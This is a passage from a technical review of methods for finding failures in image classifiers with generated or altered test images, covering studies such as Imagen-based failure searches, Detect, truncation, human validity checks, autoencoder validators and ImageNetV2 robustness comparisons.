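| Crayfish | 0.93% | chain-link fence | 0.00047% |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | chain-link fence | 1.73% |
| Persian cat | 0.11% | snow leopard | 0.00022% |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | snow leopard | 0.0032% |

A flower in the image makes ResNet-50 about 500 times as likely to mistake a fly for a bee, and a net makes it 3,700 times as likely to mistake a crayfish for a fence. These ratios are so large mainly because the mistakes are extremely rare without the flower or the net. It took 1.4 million Imagen images of flies to get 20 that ResNet-50 classified as bees, but only 2,800 images of flies on flowers to get the same number. The flower raises the overall failure rate from 0.48% to 4.11%, which better shows how much it matters in practice.

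Rare mistakes like these could also come from the generator. In a check of 2,000 pictures, Imagen drew something from the wrong family of objects in 1.45% of them, a higher rate than for all but one of ResNet-50's specific mistakes in the table. Perhaps Imagen sometimes drew a bee when the text mentioned a flower.

Another result makes it unlikely that the pictures really showed bees. Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly test with ViT-B/8, a more accurate vision transformer, which labelled only 0.0027% of the flies on flowers as bees. If 0.7% of the pictures had really shown bees, ViT-B/8 should have labelled most of those correctly. The errors were therefore almost entirely ResNet-50's. ViT-B/8 has a much milder form of the same weakness, since the flower made its mistake 13.5 times as common. Wiles and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the crayfish.

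They also generated 30 images from each prompt with DALL-E 2, a different image generator. ResNet-50 labelled none of the ordinary flies as bees, but it mislabelled nine of the 30 flies on flowers that way. A small search for real photographs suggested the same pattern.

The held-out images did not reveal this weakness. ResNet-50 misclassified 8% of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of flies by the same standard, but none as bees. That isn't surprising with so few photographs, because at a rate of 0.72%, a tester would need about 420 photographs of flies on flowers for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

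The real photographs were harder to classify than the generated ones. ResNet-50 failed on 8% of the real flies and 0.48% of Imagen's, and the gap was even wider for Persian cats (16% and 0.11%). Wiles and colleagues think Imagen generates more typical, conservative pictures than people take. Generated pictures therefore aren't necessarily harder for a network than photographs, so the high error rates in DILLEMA may be partly due to ControlNet, the edges or lost labels.

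### What the descriptions reveal and miss

Wiles and colleagues searched for other mistakes in the same way, this time considering only the network's top prediction. Showing jeeps in snow raised the rate at which ResNet-50 labeled them snowplows from 0.3% to 18%. The network labeled white, fluffy feather boas as Maltese dogs 42% of the time, compared with 5% for feather boas in general. A developer can act on descriptions like these, for instance by collecting more photographs of jeeps in snow.

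The training photographs suggest why such mistakes happen. In one generated picture, a vision transformer mistook a mushroom for a snail. The ten most similar training images all showed snails, with human skin and grass around them. The most similar training images of mushrooms had neither. The transformer had probably learned to associate human skin and grass with snails.

If the training photographs cause the failures, networks trained on them should share many failures, and they did. Wiles and colleagues used captions of difficult photographs to generate 12,332 pictures that one ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained in the same way from a different random start, misclassified 78% of them. Three larger or newer networks, trained on additional photographs, misclassified 39% to 53%. A test that only compares networks with one another, as DeepXplore does, would miss many of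 these shared mistakes.

However, the method can only describe failures that occur in the images the generator happens to produce. For Persian cats, the program settled on a green background. When Wiles and colleagues tried snow instead, the classifier was five times as likely to mistake the cats for snow leopards, and the overall failure rate rose to 8%. Imagen had probably generated too few cats in snow for the program to find this condition. Generators also distort how common some features are. About 9% of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with only around one in 10,000 real crayfish.

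### Two related methods from 2023

Testers can avoid this gap by listing the conditions in advance. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues sorted 40,000 images generated from the prompt "An image of a car" into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the images. When the prompts named each combination in turn, every combination made up at least 0.5%.

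They then tested images of minivans with different viewpoints, sizes, colours, weather and backgrounds. There were 18,720 combinations, but 1,230 were enough to include every combination of values for any three attributes. Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, generated 16 images for each of the 1,230.

One of the worst cases was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, labelled 30% of these minivans as snowplows. Adding only snow to a plain rear view caused this mistake in 3% of pictures, while the small size, the orange paint and the forest never caused it when tested separately. Arif and colleagues found that tests of single and paired alterations usually predict the effect of three together, but such predictions can miss exceptions like the orange minivan.

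Metzen and colleagues argue that these pictures really show minivans, because ConvNeXt-B, a stronger network, mistook only 1% of them for snowplows, while VGG-16, an older network, mistook 25%. But on 16 matching photographs from the web, ConvNeXt-B made the mistake six times and VGG-16 eight times. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the generated pictures exaggerated the difference between the networks.

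*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, by Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, uses existing photographs instead of generated images. A person describes a situation, such as a banana on a kitchen countertop, and the program, AdaVision, retrieves matching photographs from a collection of five billion web images. The person marks the classifier's mistakes, and AdaVision looks for more photographs like the misclassified ones. A language model suggests what to try next.

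For ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, the situations found in this way had an average failure rate of 28%, compared with 1.3% for photographs retrieved by the name of the object alone. For ResNet-50, the rates were 57% and 16%. Flaws in image generation can't explain these failures, because the pictures are real photographs. Gao and colleagues also trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 of the photographs, which raised its accuracy on new photographs of the same situations from 73% to 91% without lowering its accuracy on ImageNet. The drawbacks are that a person has to take part and that the web must already contain the right photographs.

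### Changing one attribute at a time

Editing a caption can change more of the generated image than intended. For example, changing a bird's color to blue may also lengthen its beak or soften the light. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) tried to isolate the effect of a single attribute with a program called Detect, which changes that attribute and preserves the rest of the image as far as possible.

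Detect uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that builds a picture from thousands of numbers called channels. Many channels mostly control one visible attribute, such as the height of the eyebrows. For a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, the test works like this:

1. StyleGAN creates a random face, and the program calculates which of the 9,088 channels affect the classifier's score most.
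2. It changes one of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should make the classifier less certain.
3. If the score changes by more than 40%, the program records the attribute as influential.
4. A vision-language model compares the two faces, with the help of a map of the differences, and decides whether the glasses themselves changed.

With $f(x)$ for the classifier's score on the original face and $f(x')$ for the score on the altered one, the condition in the third step is

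$$|f(x') - f(x)| > 0.4\,|f(x)|$$

If the score passes this threshold but the glasses stayed the same, the classifier is relying on something irrelevant.

Chen and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on photographs of celebrities. One was a ResNet-50 in which they fine-tuned every layer. The other was SWAG ViT, a vision transformer whose main layers they left unchanged.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG ViT |
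|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Altered faces with a large change in score | 415 | 168 |
| Of these, faces whose glasses changed | 329 (79%) | 55 (33%) |
| Relevant share of influential channels | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The two classifiers differ in accuracy by about half a percentage point on held-out images, but they rely on different cues. Apart from the glasses themselves, ResNet-50 responded to the style of the frames, the height of the eyebrows and clothing. SWAG ViT responded more to the width of the face, the lighting and the exposure. These differences, which the accuracy figures don't show, could help someone choose a classifier for a badly lit entrance.

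The last row of the table is less certain than the others. For SWAG ViT, Chen and colleagues count 39 relevant and 56 irrelevant channels, a total of 95, although they analysed only 60. They must have counted many channels as both, so the same channel seems to change the glasses in some faces but not in others. The overlap is smaller for ResNet-50, where the counts add up to 104 for 94 analysed channels.

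A large change in score isn't necessarily a failure. If the score for "glasses" falls from 10 to 5, the 50% drop passes the 40% threshold, but the probability only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%. Detect's comparison shows what could mislead a classifier, but not how often it would. It also covers only two classifiers, which differ in both design and training, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in their results. Chen and colleagues suspect that the unadjusted layers of SWAG ViT are the cause.

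In a second stage, Detect keeps changing the relevant attributes until the classifier's answer flips, and the vision-language model labels the resulting faces. ResNet-50 classified 93.5% of one set of these faces correctly. After its last layer was trained further on other faces from Detect, it classified the whole set correctly. Its accuracy on the held-out celebrity photographs stayed at 99.7%, so those photographs showed neither the weakness nor the improvement. But the training and test faces came from the same generator and the same labelling model, so the perfect score may not mean much for photographs.

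Changing single attributes is fast. Detect took 1.3 seconds per test for glasses, while Mimicry, an earlier program that mixes the numbers used to generate pictures of two classes, took 97. Detect's pictures also stayed much closer to the originals. On a car detector, though, Mimicry's pictures came nearer to the point where the answer changes, perhaps because one small change is less likely to alter a robust detector's answer.

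Detect needs a StyleGAN that can generate good images of the subject and a vision-language model that can identify which features are relevant to the classification. Identifying these features for dog breeds takes expert knowledge, so Chen and colleagues left out that step. Without it, Detect can find changes in the classifier's prediction but can't determine whether they are mistakes.

### How typical a generated picture should be

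StyleGAN also has a setting that controls how unusual its pictures are. It represents each picture as a list of numbers $w$, and a program can pull this list towards the average list $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w})$$

With $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, while with $\psi = 0.6$ a number that was 2 above its average ends up 1.2 above it. This is called truncation, a form of latent regularisation. Lower values of $\psi$ give more realistic but less varied pictures.

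In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested the effect on Mimicry with small classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Mimicry started with a picture of one class and mixed in more and more of another class until the classifier changed its answer. It produced 25 such pictures for each setting. Two people who didn't know the setting then judged whether each picture still showed its original class.

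The table gives the number of valid pictures out of 25, followed by the number of random starting points the program needed. The adaptive version lowers $\psi$ separately for each starting point until the picture passes an automatic check.

| Dataset | No truncation | $\psi = 0.6$ | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 (504) | 20 (455) | 15 (161) |
| Fashion MNIST | 23 (431) | 24 (392) | 22 (169) |
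| CIFAR-10 | 13 (275) | 17 (158) | 13 (255) |

On MNIST, moderate truncation nearly doubled the number of valid failures, which is probably a real effect even with 25 pictures per setting. The difference on CIFAR-10 is only four pictures and could easily be chance. The adaptive version saved a lot of work on the first two datasets because it recovered starting points that the program would otherwise have discarded, and these tended to lie close to the point where the classifier changes its answer. It helped very little on CIFAR-10.

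Merabishvili and colleagues also report a fault rate, which is the number of valid failures divided by the number of starting points. On MNIST, it rises from 2.2% without truncation to 9.3% with the adaptive version. The rate measures how efficiently the program finds failures. A higher value doesn't mean the classifier is worse, since the classifier was the same throughout.

They compared this with a simpler search that only lowers $\psi$, without mixing, until the classifier's answer changes. They favour mixing in the abstract but call the simpler search the most efficient in the discussion. In their results, the simpler search was far more efficient on Fashion MNIST, where it found 25 valid failures from 93 starting points, but mixing at its best setting was more efficient on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

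Truncation increases validity but makes the pictures less varied. On MNIST, the average visual difference between the valid pictures fell by about a fifth at $\psi = 0.6$, from 0.194 to 0.152. Truncation favours typical pictures, which are already common in an ordinary held-out test set, and removes some of the unusual ones that testers wanted from generative models.

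## Whether generated test images are valid

In the truncation experiment, people rejected 14 of the 25 handwritten digits that Mimicry had produced without truncation, although the classifier's prediction had changed on all 25. Most test input generators don't include a human check. They assume that the variant still shows the seed's class and report a failure whenever the prediction changes. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked people what the images from five generators showed. For house numbers, most of the reported failures were not classifier errors.

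### Realism, validity and label preservation

A test image is valid if people can recognize it as one of the classes the classifier was trained on, whether or not it looks realistic. A digitally altered dog can look nothing like a photograph and still be valid, because anyone can see that it is a dog. A photograph of a car is not a valid test for a classifier trained only on animals. Even a realistic, valid image can have the wrong label. If a generator turns a house number 5 into a clear 1 but the image keeps the label 5, the tester will record a classifier's correct answer of "1" as an error.

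Searching for failures makes wrong labels more common among the results. Suppose that 2% of a generator's variants no longer show the seed's class, and that the classifier gets 99% of the others right. Out of 1,000 variants, it misclassifies about 10 of the 980 correctly labelled ones. It also classifies most of the 20 mislabelled variants by what they now show, and the tester counts those answers as errors. Only about a third of the roughly 30 reported failures are therefore real. With a weaker classifier that gets 90% of the correctly labelled variants right, about 83% of the reported failures are real. In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that pictures that fooled a good classifier were more likely to be invalid than those that fooled a poor one.

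### Five generators and 220 people

The five generators alter pictures in different ways:

- **DeepXplore** changes the lighting or covers parts of the picture. Riccio and Tonella adapted it to test one classifier instead of comparing several.
- **DLFuzz** adds faint noise that makes a wrong answer more likely and activates more neurons.
- **SinVAD** adds random amounts to the list of numbers from which a generative model builds the picture.
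- **Feature Perturbations** changes the outputs of a GAN's early layers, which control large features of the picture, and keeps them within the range seen in training.
- **DeepJanus** traces a digit as a line drawing, moves the points that define its curves, and turns the drawing back into pixels.

Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all starting from the digit 5. For ImageNet, each produced only 20, all of pizza. DeepJanus was not tested on ImageNet because it cannot represent a photograph as a simple drawing. The digit classifiers were small convolutional networks, and the ImageNet classifier was VGG-16, a 2014 design.

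Riccio and Tonella then recruited 220 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that it was not a digit or house number. For the pizza images, they could choose pizza, the classifier's answer, another real object or no real object. Riccio and Tonella discarded images when the two people disagreed about whether they were valid.

If $v$ is the share of images that are valid and $p$ is the share of valid images that keep their label, the yield of real failures is

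$$Y = v \times p$$

The table shows both shares and how often the two people agreed about validity. The yield in the last column counts only images they agreed on.

| Dataset | Generator | People agreed | Valid | Label kept, of valid images | Real failures per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 75 |
| | DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99 |
| | SinVAD | 96% | 100% | 58% | 58 |
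| | Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 53 |
| | DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 61 |
| | DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 48 |
| | SinVAD | 74% | 90% | 9% | 8 |
| | Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 37 |
| | DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 5 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85 |
| | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95 |
| | SinVAD | 50% | 60% | 83% | 50 |
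| | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |

A valid test image must also keep its original label to expose a real failure. People recognised 90% of SinVAD's SVHN images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, so about 8 in 100 were real failures. Across the five generators, an average of 38% of valid SVHN images kept their label. By contrast, about 99 in 100 of DLFuzz's handwritten digits were real failures.

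The true yields are probably lower than the table suggests, because the images that Riccio and Tonella discarded are likely to be the hardest to read. They discarded between a quarter and a third of the SVHN house numbers. If every discarded image is counted as unusable, SinVAD's yield falls from 8% to 6% on SVHN and from 50% to 25% on pizza. Some of the trouble with SVHN may come from the dataset, whose small pictures often include parts of neighbouring digits, but the study gives no comparable figures for unaltered house numbers.

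The ImageNet results are weak evidence about photographs in general. A perfect score on 20 pictures is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%, and pizza is easier to recognise than a particular breed of dog.

A generator can also have a high yield of valid images because it explores very little. DLFuzz's images keep their labels because they are almost identical to their seeds, and Riccio and Tonella consider such faint noise more relevant to deliberate attacks than to ordinary use. SinVAD can produce digits unlike any in the dataset, but it does not limit its latent values to the range seen in training, which probably explains many of its changed labels and meaningless images. DeepXplore's lighting rule made some images unrecognisable, as happened with the road scenes.

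### Checking images with an autoencoder

Paying two people to check every generated image removes much of the advantage of generating tests automatically. Riccio and Tonella therefore compared people's answers with those of two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder usually reconstructs images unlike those poorly, so the validators reject any image whose reconstruction differs too much from the original.

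They set the limit differently. SelfOracle looks only at the training images. It fits a curve to their reconstruction errors $E$ and chooses the limit $\tau$ that only one training image in 10,000 should exceed:

$$P(E > \tau) = 0.0001$$

DAIV also needs a set of pictures that are certainly invalid and picks the limit that best separates them from the training images. Riccio and Tonella used pictures of clothing as the invalid set for MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN and celebrity faces for ImageNet.

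The validators accepted 84% of the generated images on average and agreed with people 78% of the time. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a program that accepted every image would have agreed with people 88% of the time, averaged the same way, because people judged most of the images valid.

The weakness is clearer in the raw counts for the 914 images on which the two people agreed:

| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
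|---|---|---|
| Valid images accepted | 603 | 712 |
| Valid images rejected | 216 | 107 |
| Invalid images accepted | 55 | 66 |
| Invalid images rejected | 40 | 29 |

Both validators rejected far more good images than bad ones. These counts include no rejections of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, but the paper also reports that SelfOracle accepted only 85% of them, so SelfOracle may have done slightly worse than the counts show.

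Even the correct rejections came mostly from validators rejecting all or nearly all of a generator's images. All 29 of SelfOracle's correct rejections were among DeepJanus's house numbers, where it rejected 75 of the 76 images. DAIV rejected all 76. Among DeepXplore's house numbers, DAIV rejected 60% of the valid images and 63% of the invalid ones, so its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether a person could read the number. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, the validators accepted all 18 invalid images and rejected most of the 75 valid ones.

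The validators reject some valid images and accept some invalid ones because they measure resemblance to the training images, while people judge whether they can recognise what an image shows. Every MNIST digit has a plain black background, so an autoencoder trained on MNIST reconstructs a grey or speckled background badly, even when the digit is readable. DeepJanus generates its house numbers in black and white, which is rare among colour photographs of houses, but people could still read 46 of them.

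ImageNet causes the opposite problem. Both validators accepted every generated ImageNet picture, including four from SinVAD that people considered invalid. One of SinVAD's pictures was an incoherent patchwork of familiar textures. ImageNet photographs contain so many textures, edges and colours that the autoencoder can rebuild almost any mixture of them. It could also rebuild many of the celebrity faces, so they did not help DAIV set a clear limit.

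Neither validator checks whether an image's label is correct. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits can reconstruct a clear 1 as easily as a 5, so both validators accepted all of SinVAD's house-number images, most of which had the wrong label.

### Yields with diffusion models

Better image generators do not automatically solve this problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, using the same search program for each. Earlier comparisons had varied both the generator and the search, so it was hard to tell which affected the results.

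Each generator produced 100 starting images per task, and the search used the ones the classifier got right. It made 25 random changes to the numbers an image was generated from, kept the ten that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and combined and changed them again, for up to 250 rounds. Maryam and colleagues tried both small and large changes. In total, 364 people then judged the misclassified images, with two people judging each image.

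Each entry in the table shows how many of the failures reported for the large changes were valid and had kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

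These shares count an image as invalid if the two people disagreed about it, so they are lower than Riccio and Tonella's method would give for the same images. But both studies found that only a small minority of the reported failures on house numbers were real.

Stable Diffusion was by far the best generator for photographs and the worst for digits. It was trained on large colour pictures, and Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple digits contain too little detail for it. The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 starting teddy bears, and 9 of those 14 led to real failures. Stable Diffusion produced 46 real failures from the same number of attempts.

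Diffusion models preserved the labels of 37 CIFAR-10 images and GANs preserved 5, a ratio of about seven to one. The paper reports this as up to 32 times as many, but 32 is the difference between the two counts. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger changes reduce validity or label preservation. That holds for most of the tasks, but not for Stable Diffusion's images of house numbers, where small changes gave 15 real failures out of 66 and large ones gave 4 out of 95.

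A more controlled way of using diffusion models seems to preserve more labels. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduced HyNeA, which attaches a second network to a diffusion model and trains that network separately for each picture. The training pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer and penalises changes to the pixels. On ImageNet, HyNeA needed about 25 attempts per picture, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry.

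People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed their class, compared with 46% for the diffusion method from Maryam's benchmark and 29% for Mimicry. They also rated the realism of HyNeA's images at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 and 0.39 for the other two.

The comparison with the older diffusion method is weak because it uses only four pictures, two of pizza and two of teddy bears. HyNeA and Mimicry each had 20 pictures from ten classes. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and their agreement was modest, at 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their task was also easier than in the other studies, because they only had to say whether a named class was present. Three of the ten classes were sharks and two were rays, so people who can't tell a tiger shark from a great white may not have noticed if one had become the other.

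Diffusion models can also lose details that matter to the user. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, studied 847 photographs of equipment on South Korean power poles. A company had used a diffusion model to add light, moderate and heavy rain, fog and snow to test whether its fault detector would work in Canada. Two trained people checked the results, and experts at the company then checked whether each defect in the original, such as a cracked insulator, was still visible.

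After Ghobari and colleagues removed the pictures on which the two raters disagreed, 6,493 remained, and only 54% of these were valid. Their standard was stricter than Riccio and Tonella's because they also rejected pictures with unnatural lighting or objects the model had added. Small details seem especially likely to be lost. In the simulated street scenes that Baresi and colleagues redrew, people confirmed that pedestrians were still there in 11 of 13 cases and vehicles in all 24.

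### Combining automatic checks with people

Ghobari and colleagues tried to reduce the amount of checking people have to do. Their program, HiL-TV, compares each altered picture with its original on 13 measures, including an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the visual information score that Hu and colleagues used for simple corruptions. An ordinary classification program, such as a random forest, learns from a labelled sample which combinations of scores indicate a valid picture. When its confidence is too low, a person judges whether the picture is valid, and HiL-TV adds that judgment to the training data and runs the classification again.

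On the power-pole pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of them, and 99% when they labelled 43%. These figures include the pictures that people labelled, all of which count as correct. When people labelled 19.5%, the program was right on about 95% of the pictures it judged by itself. On a set of altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 82% to reach 99% accuracy, so a tester might as well check all pictures that small by hand.

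With equal amounts of labelled data, the 13 measures together were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than the visual information score alone and 15 points more accurate than the autoencoder alone. Asking people about the uncertain cases raised accuracy by another 7.5 points. But the program learned from labels for the same kinds of alteration it later classified, so a tester who switches to a new generator would probably need new labels.

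Researchers have also begun to train validators to match human judgement, as Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) do in *DeepNaqqal*. But Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) point out in *VLTest* that this validator predicts only whether an image is valid, not whether its original label is still correct.

### Vision-language models as judges

A tester can check the label directly by asking a vision-language model what a picture shows. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge 40 driving photographs to which six programs had added fog, rain, snow or darkness. A picture passed if the added condition looked convincing and the rest of the scene had stayed the same. Pictures from the best generative model passed about 3.6 times as often as those from the best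 rule-based program. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate, while night was difficult.

The three judges also rejected some real photographs of bad weather, and for most conditions they accepted the best generated pictures at least as often as real ones. They may have favored typical rain or snow, which a generator is good at producing. But the two tests differed, since the judges assessed each generated picture beside its original and each real photograph by itself. Ruck and colleagues did not compare the judges' verdicts with people's.

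Duan and colleagues did make that comparison. Their program, VLTest, looks for failures in vision-language models by altering a picture, the question about it, or both. When the tested model's answer changes, a judge first decides whether the original answer is still correct, without seeing the model's new answer. It then checks the new answer. This order keeps a plausible wrong answer from influencing how the judge interprets the picture.

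VLTest also includes the control that DILLEMA lacked. It rebuilds each seed with its image generator before making any deliberate change. It uses the seed only if the judge confirms that the expected answer is still right for the rebuilt image and the tested model still answers correctly. Every comparison starts from the rebuilt image, so an error caused by the rebuilding alone does not count as a new failure.

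In tests of eight models, the judge confirmed 82% of the suspected failures. People checked a sample of the confirmed failures and agreed with 89% to 95% of them, depending on the group, so roughly three quarters of the suspected failures were both confirmed and real. Because the sample included only confirmed failures, it can't be used to estimate how many real ones the judge rejected. If the judge makes the same mistake on an altered image as the tested model, it will wrongly label the correct answer as changed and reject a weakness that both models share.

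## Whether failures on altered images carry over to real photographs

When a classifier misses a bus in an image with added fog, a person can confirm that the image still shows a bus, but testing whether the classifier would also miss one in real fog requires photographs. The largest study tested 204 classifiers on both altered images and new, unaltered ones. Smaller studies compared one alteration with photographs of the same condition, or photographed the same thing more than once.

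### A second set of ImageNet photographs

Classifiers lose accuracy on new photographs even when these come from the same source as the original ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured this loss on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs in the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and gave the workers who checked them the instructions used for ImageNet.

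Most classifiers lost between 10 and 14 percentage points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%. But the ranking of the classifiers barely changed, and a straight line predicted the new accuracy well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point of accuracy gained on the old test images came with 1.11 points on the new ones. This counts against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their networks to the old images over the years, which would have made later gains smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost to its old level. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later analysis that attributed much of the drop to statistical bias in the selection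 and put the corrected drop at only 3.6 points.

### Effective robustness

As with corruption scores, a high score on difficult photographs may reflect only a classifier's general quality. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tried to separate robustness from general quality. They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Of these, 78 had ordinary ImageNet training. Most of the others had a design or training method meant to make them robust, or had learned from far more data.

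Their example has two classifiers. The accuracy of one falls from 80% on the held-out images to 75% on new photographs, while the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. To compare them fairly, Taori and colleagues ask how well an ordinary classifier with the same held-out accuracy would have done. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the held-out images, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the new ones, and $\beta(x)$ for the new accuracy expected of an ordinary classifier with held-out accuracy $x$. The effective robustness is

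$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

With the straight line from ImageNetV2 as the baseline, the expected accuracies are 68.6% and 79.7%. The first classifier is then 6.4 points better than expected and the second 3.7 points worse. (Taori and colleagues fit their own line to rescaled accuracies, which changes such figures slightly.)

A training method can raise effective robustness without producing a useful classifier. One ResNet-50 trained on defocused images did 1.3 points better than expected on ImageNetV2, but it classified only 31.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. A worthwhile method should therefore also improve relative robustness, which the study reports as the difference in accuracy on the new images between a network trained with the method and the same network trained without it.

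For ImageNetV2, the baseline fits the 78 ordinary classifiers almost perfectly ($r^2$ = 1.00 after rounding), so held-out accuracy explains practically all the differences between them. The fit is also close, with an $r^2$ of 0.95, for both ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes, and one of two sets of video frames. It is looser for the other set of frames (0.83).

### What corruption scores predict

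When the 78 ordinary classifiers were left out, the correlation between a classifier's effective robustness on corrupted images and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other.

Three of the networks show what this means in practice:

| Network | Accuracy, ImageNet | Average accuracy, corrupted images | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
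|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 73.4% | 35.7% | −0.09 points |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 40.5% | +0.12 points |
| ResNet-50 trained on four corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.05 points |

The last network is 16 points better than the first on corrupted images, partly because it trained on some of the same corruptions, but it is no better on new photographs.

The correlation does not show that failures on altered images are unreal. Recht and colleagues designed ImageNetV2 to resemble ImageNet, so it probably contains few photographs taken in fog or ruined by noise. The correlation compares networks by their average scores, to show whether those with unusually good corruption scores also do unusually well on another set of ordinary photographs. Someone testing a traffic camera needs to know whether a network that fails on blurred variants also fails on blurred photographs, and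 the correlation does not show this.

The networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 also varied little. Most were within about a point of the baseline, and even the best of the highly accurate ones beat it by only 2.1 points. With 10,000 photographs, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is nearly half a point. Some of this error cancels out because every network was tested on the same photographs, but the rest would weaken any correlation.

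Some corruptions predicted failures on real photographs better than others did. The table gives correlations for the images from the published benchmark. The first row differs slightly from the 0.24 above because the study reports two versions of that figure.

| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
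| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Brightness changes and blur are common in everyday photographs, which may explain why performance on images altered in these ways predicts performance on real photographs better than performance on noisy images does. Video frames are often blurred or heavily compressed, and even average performance over all corruptions predicts performance on them fairly well.

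These correlations are fragile, though. When the researchers generated Gaussian blur with their own program instead of using the benchmark's saved files, its correlation with ObjectNet changed from 0.40 to −0.07. The saved files have also gone through JPEG compression, so the benchmark's "blur" score partly measures the effect of compression. Training on an alteration that predicts performance on real photographs also doesn't necessarily improve that performance. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes did 0.28 points worse than expected on ImageNetV2.

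Another experiment with the same networks used neighbouring video frames, which people can barely tell apart. A network passed only if it classified the main frame and every similar nearby frame (up to 20) correctly, so the test resembles measuring worst-case accuracy under small shifts. Gu and colleagues had earlier reported a correlation of about 0.95 between steadiness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues found lower correlations, between 0.1 and 0.5, partly because they corrected for ordinary accuracy.

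Training on images with altered colour saturation made one of their networks much less sensitive to saturation changes but barely helped it on video. The network lost 1 point when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary network, and 18 points on the video test, compared with 19.

Training against tiny worst-case pixel changes did make networks steadier than expected from their ordinary accuracy, by an average of 6.7 points on one of the video sets. But this training also makes networks less accurate overall. The ResNet-50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50 on the same frames.

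### Blurred photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues compared real and artificial blur more directly. They searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They then compared networks' errors on these photographs with their errors on the four kinds of artificial blur in ImageNet-C.

Several of the networks were trained with DeepAugment, which was introduced in the same work. It alters some of the internal values of a network built to compress or enlarge images, then passes each training picture through that network, which distorts the picture but leaves it recognisable.

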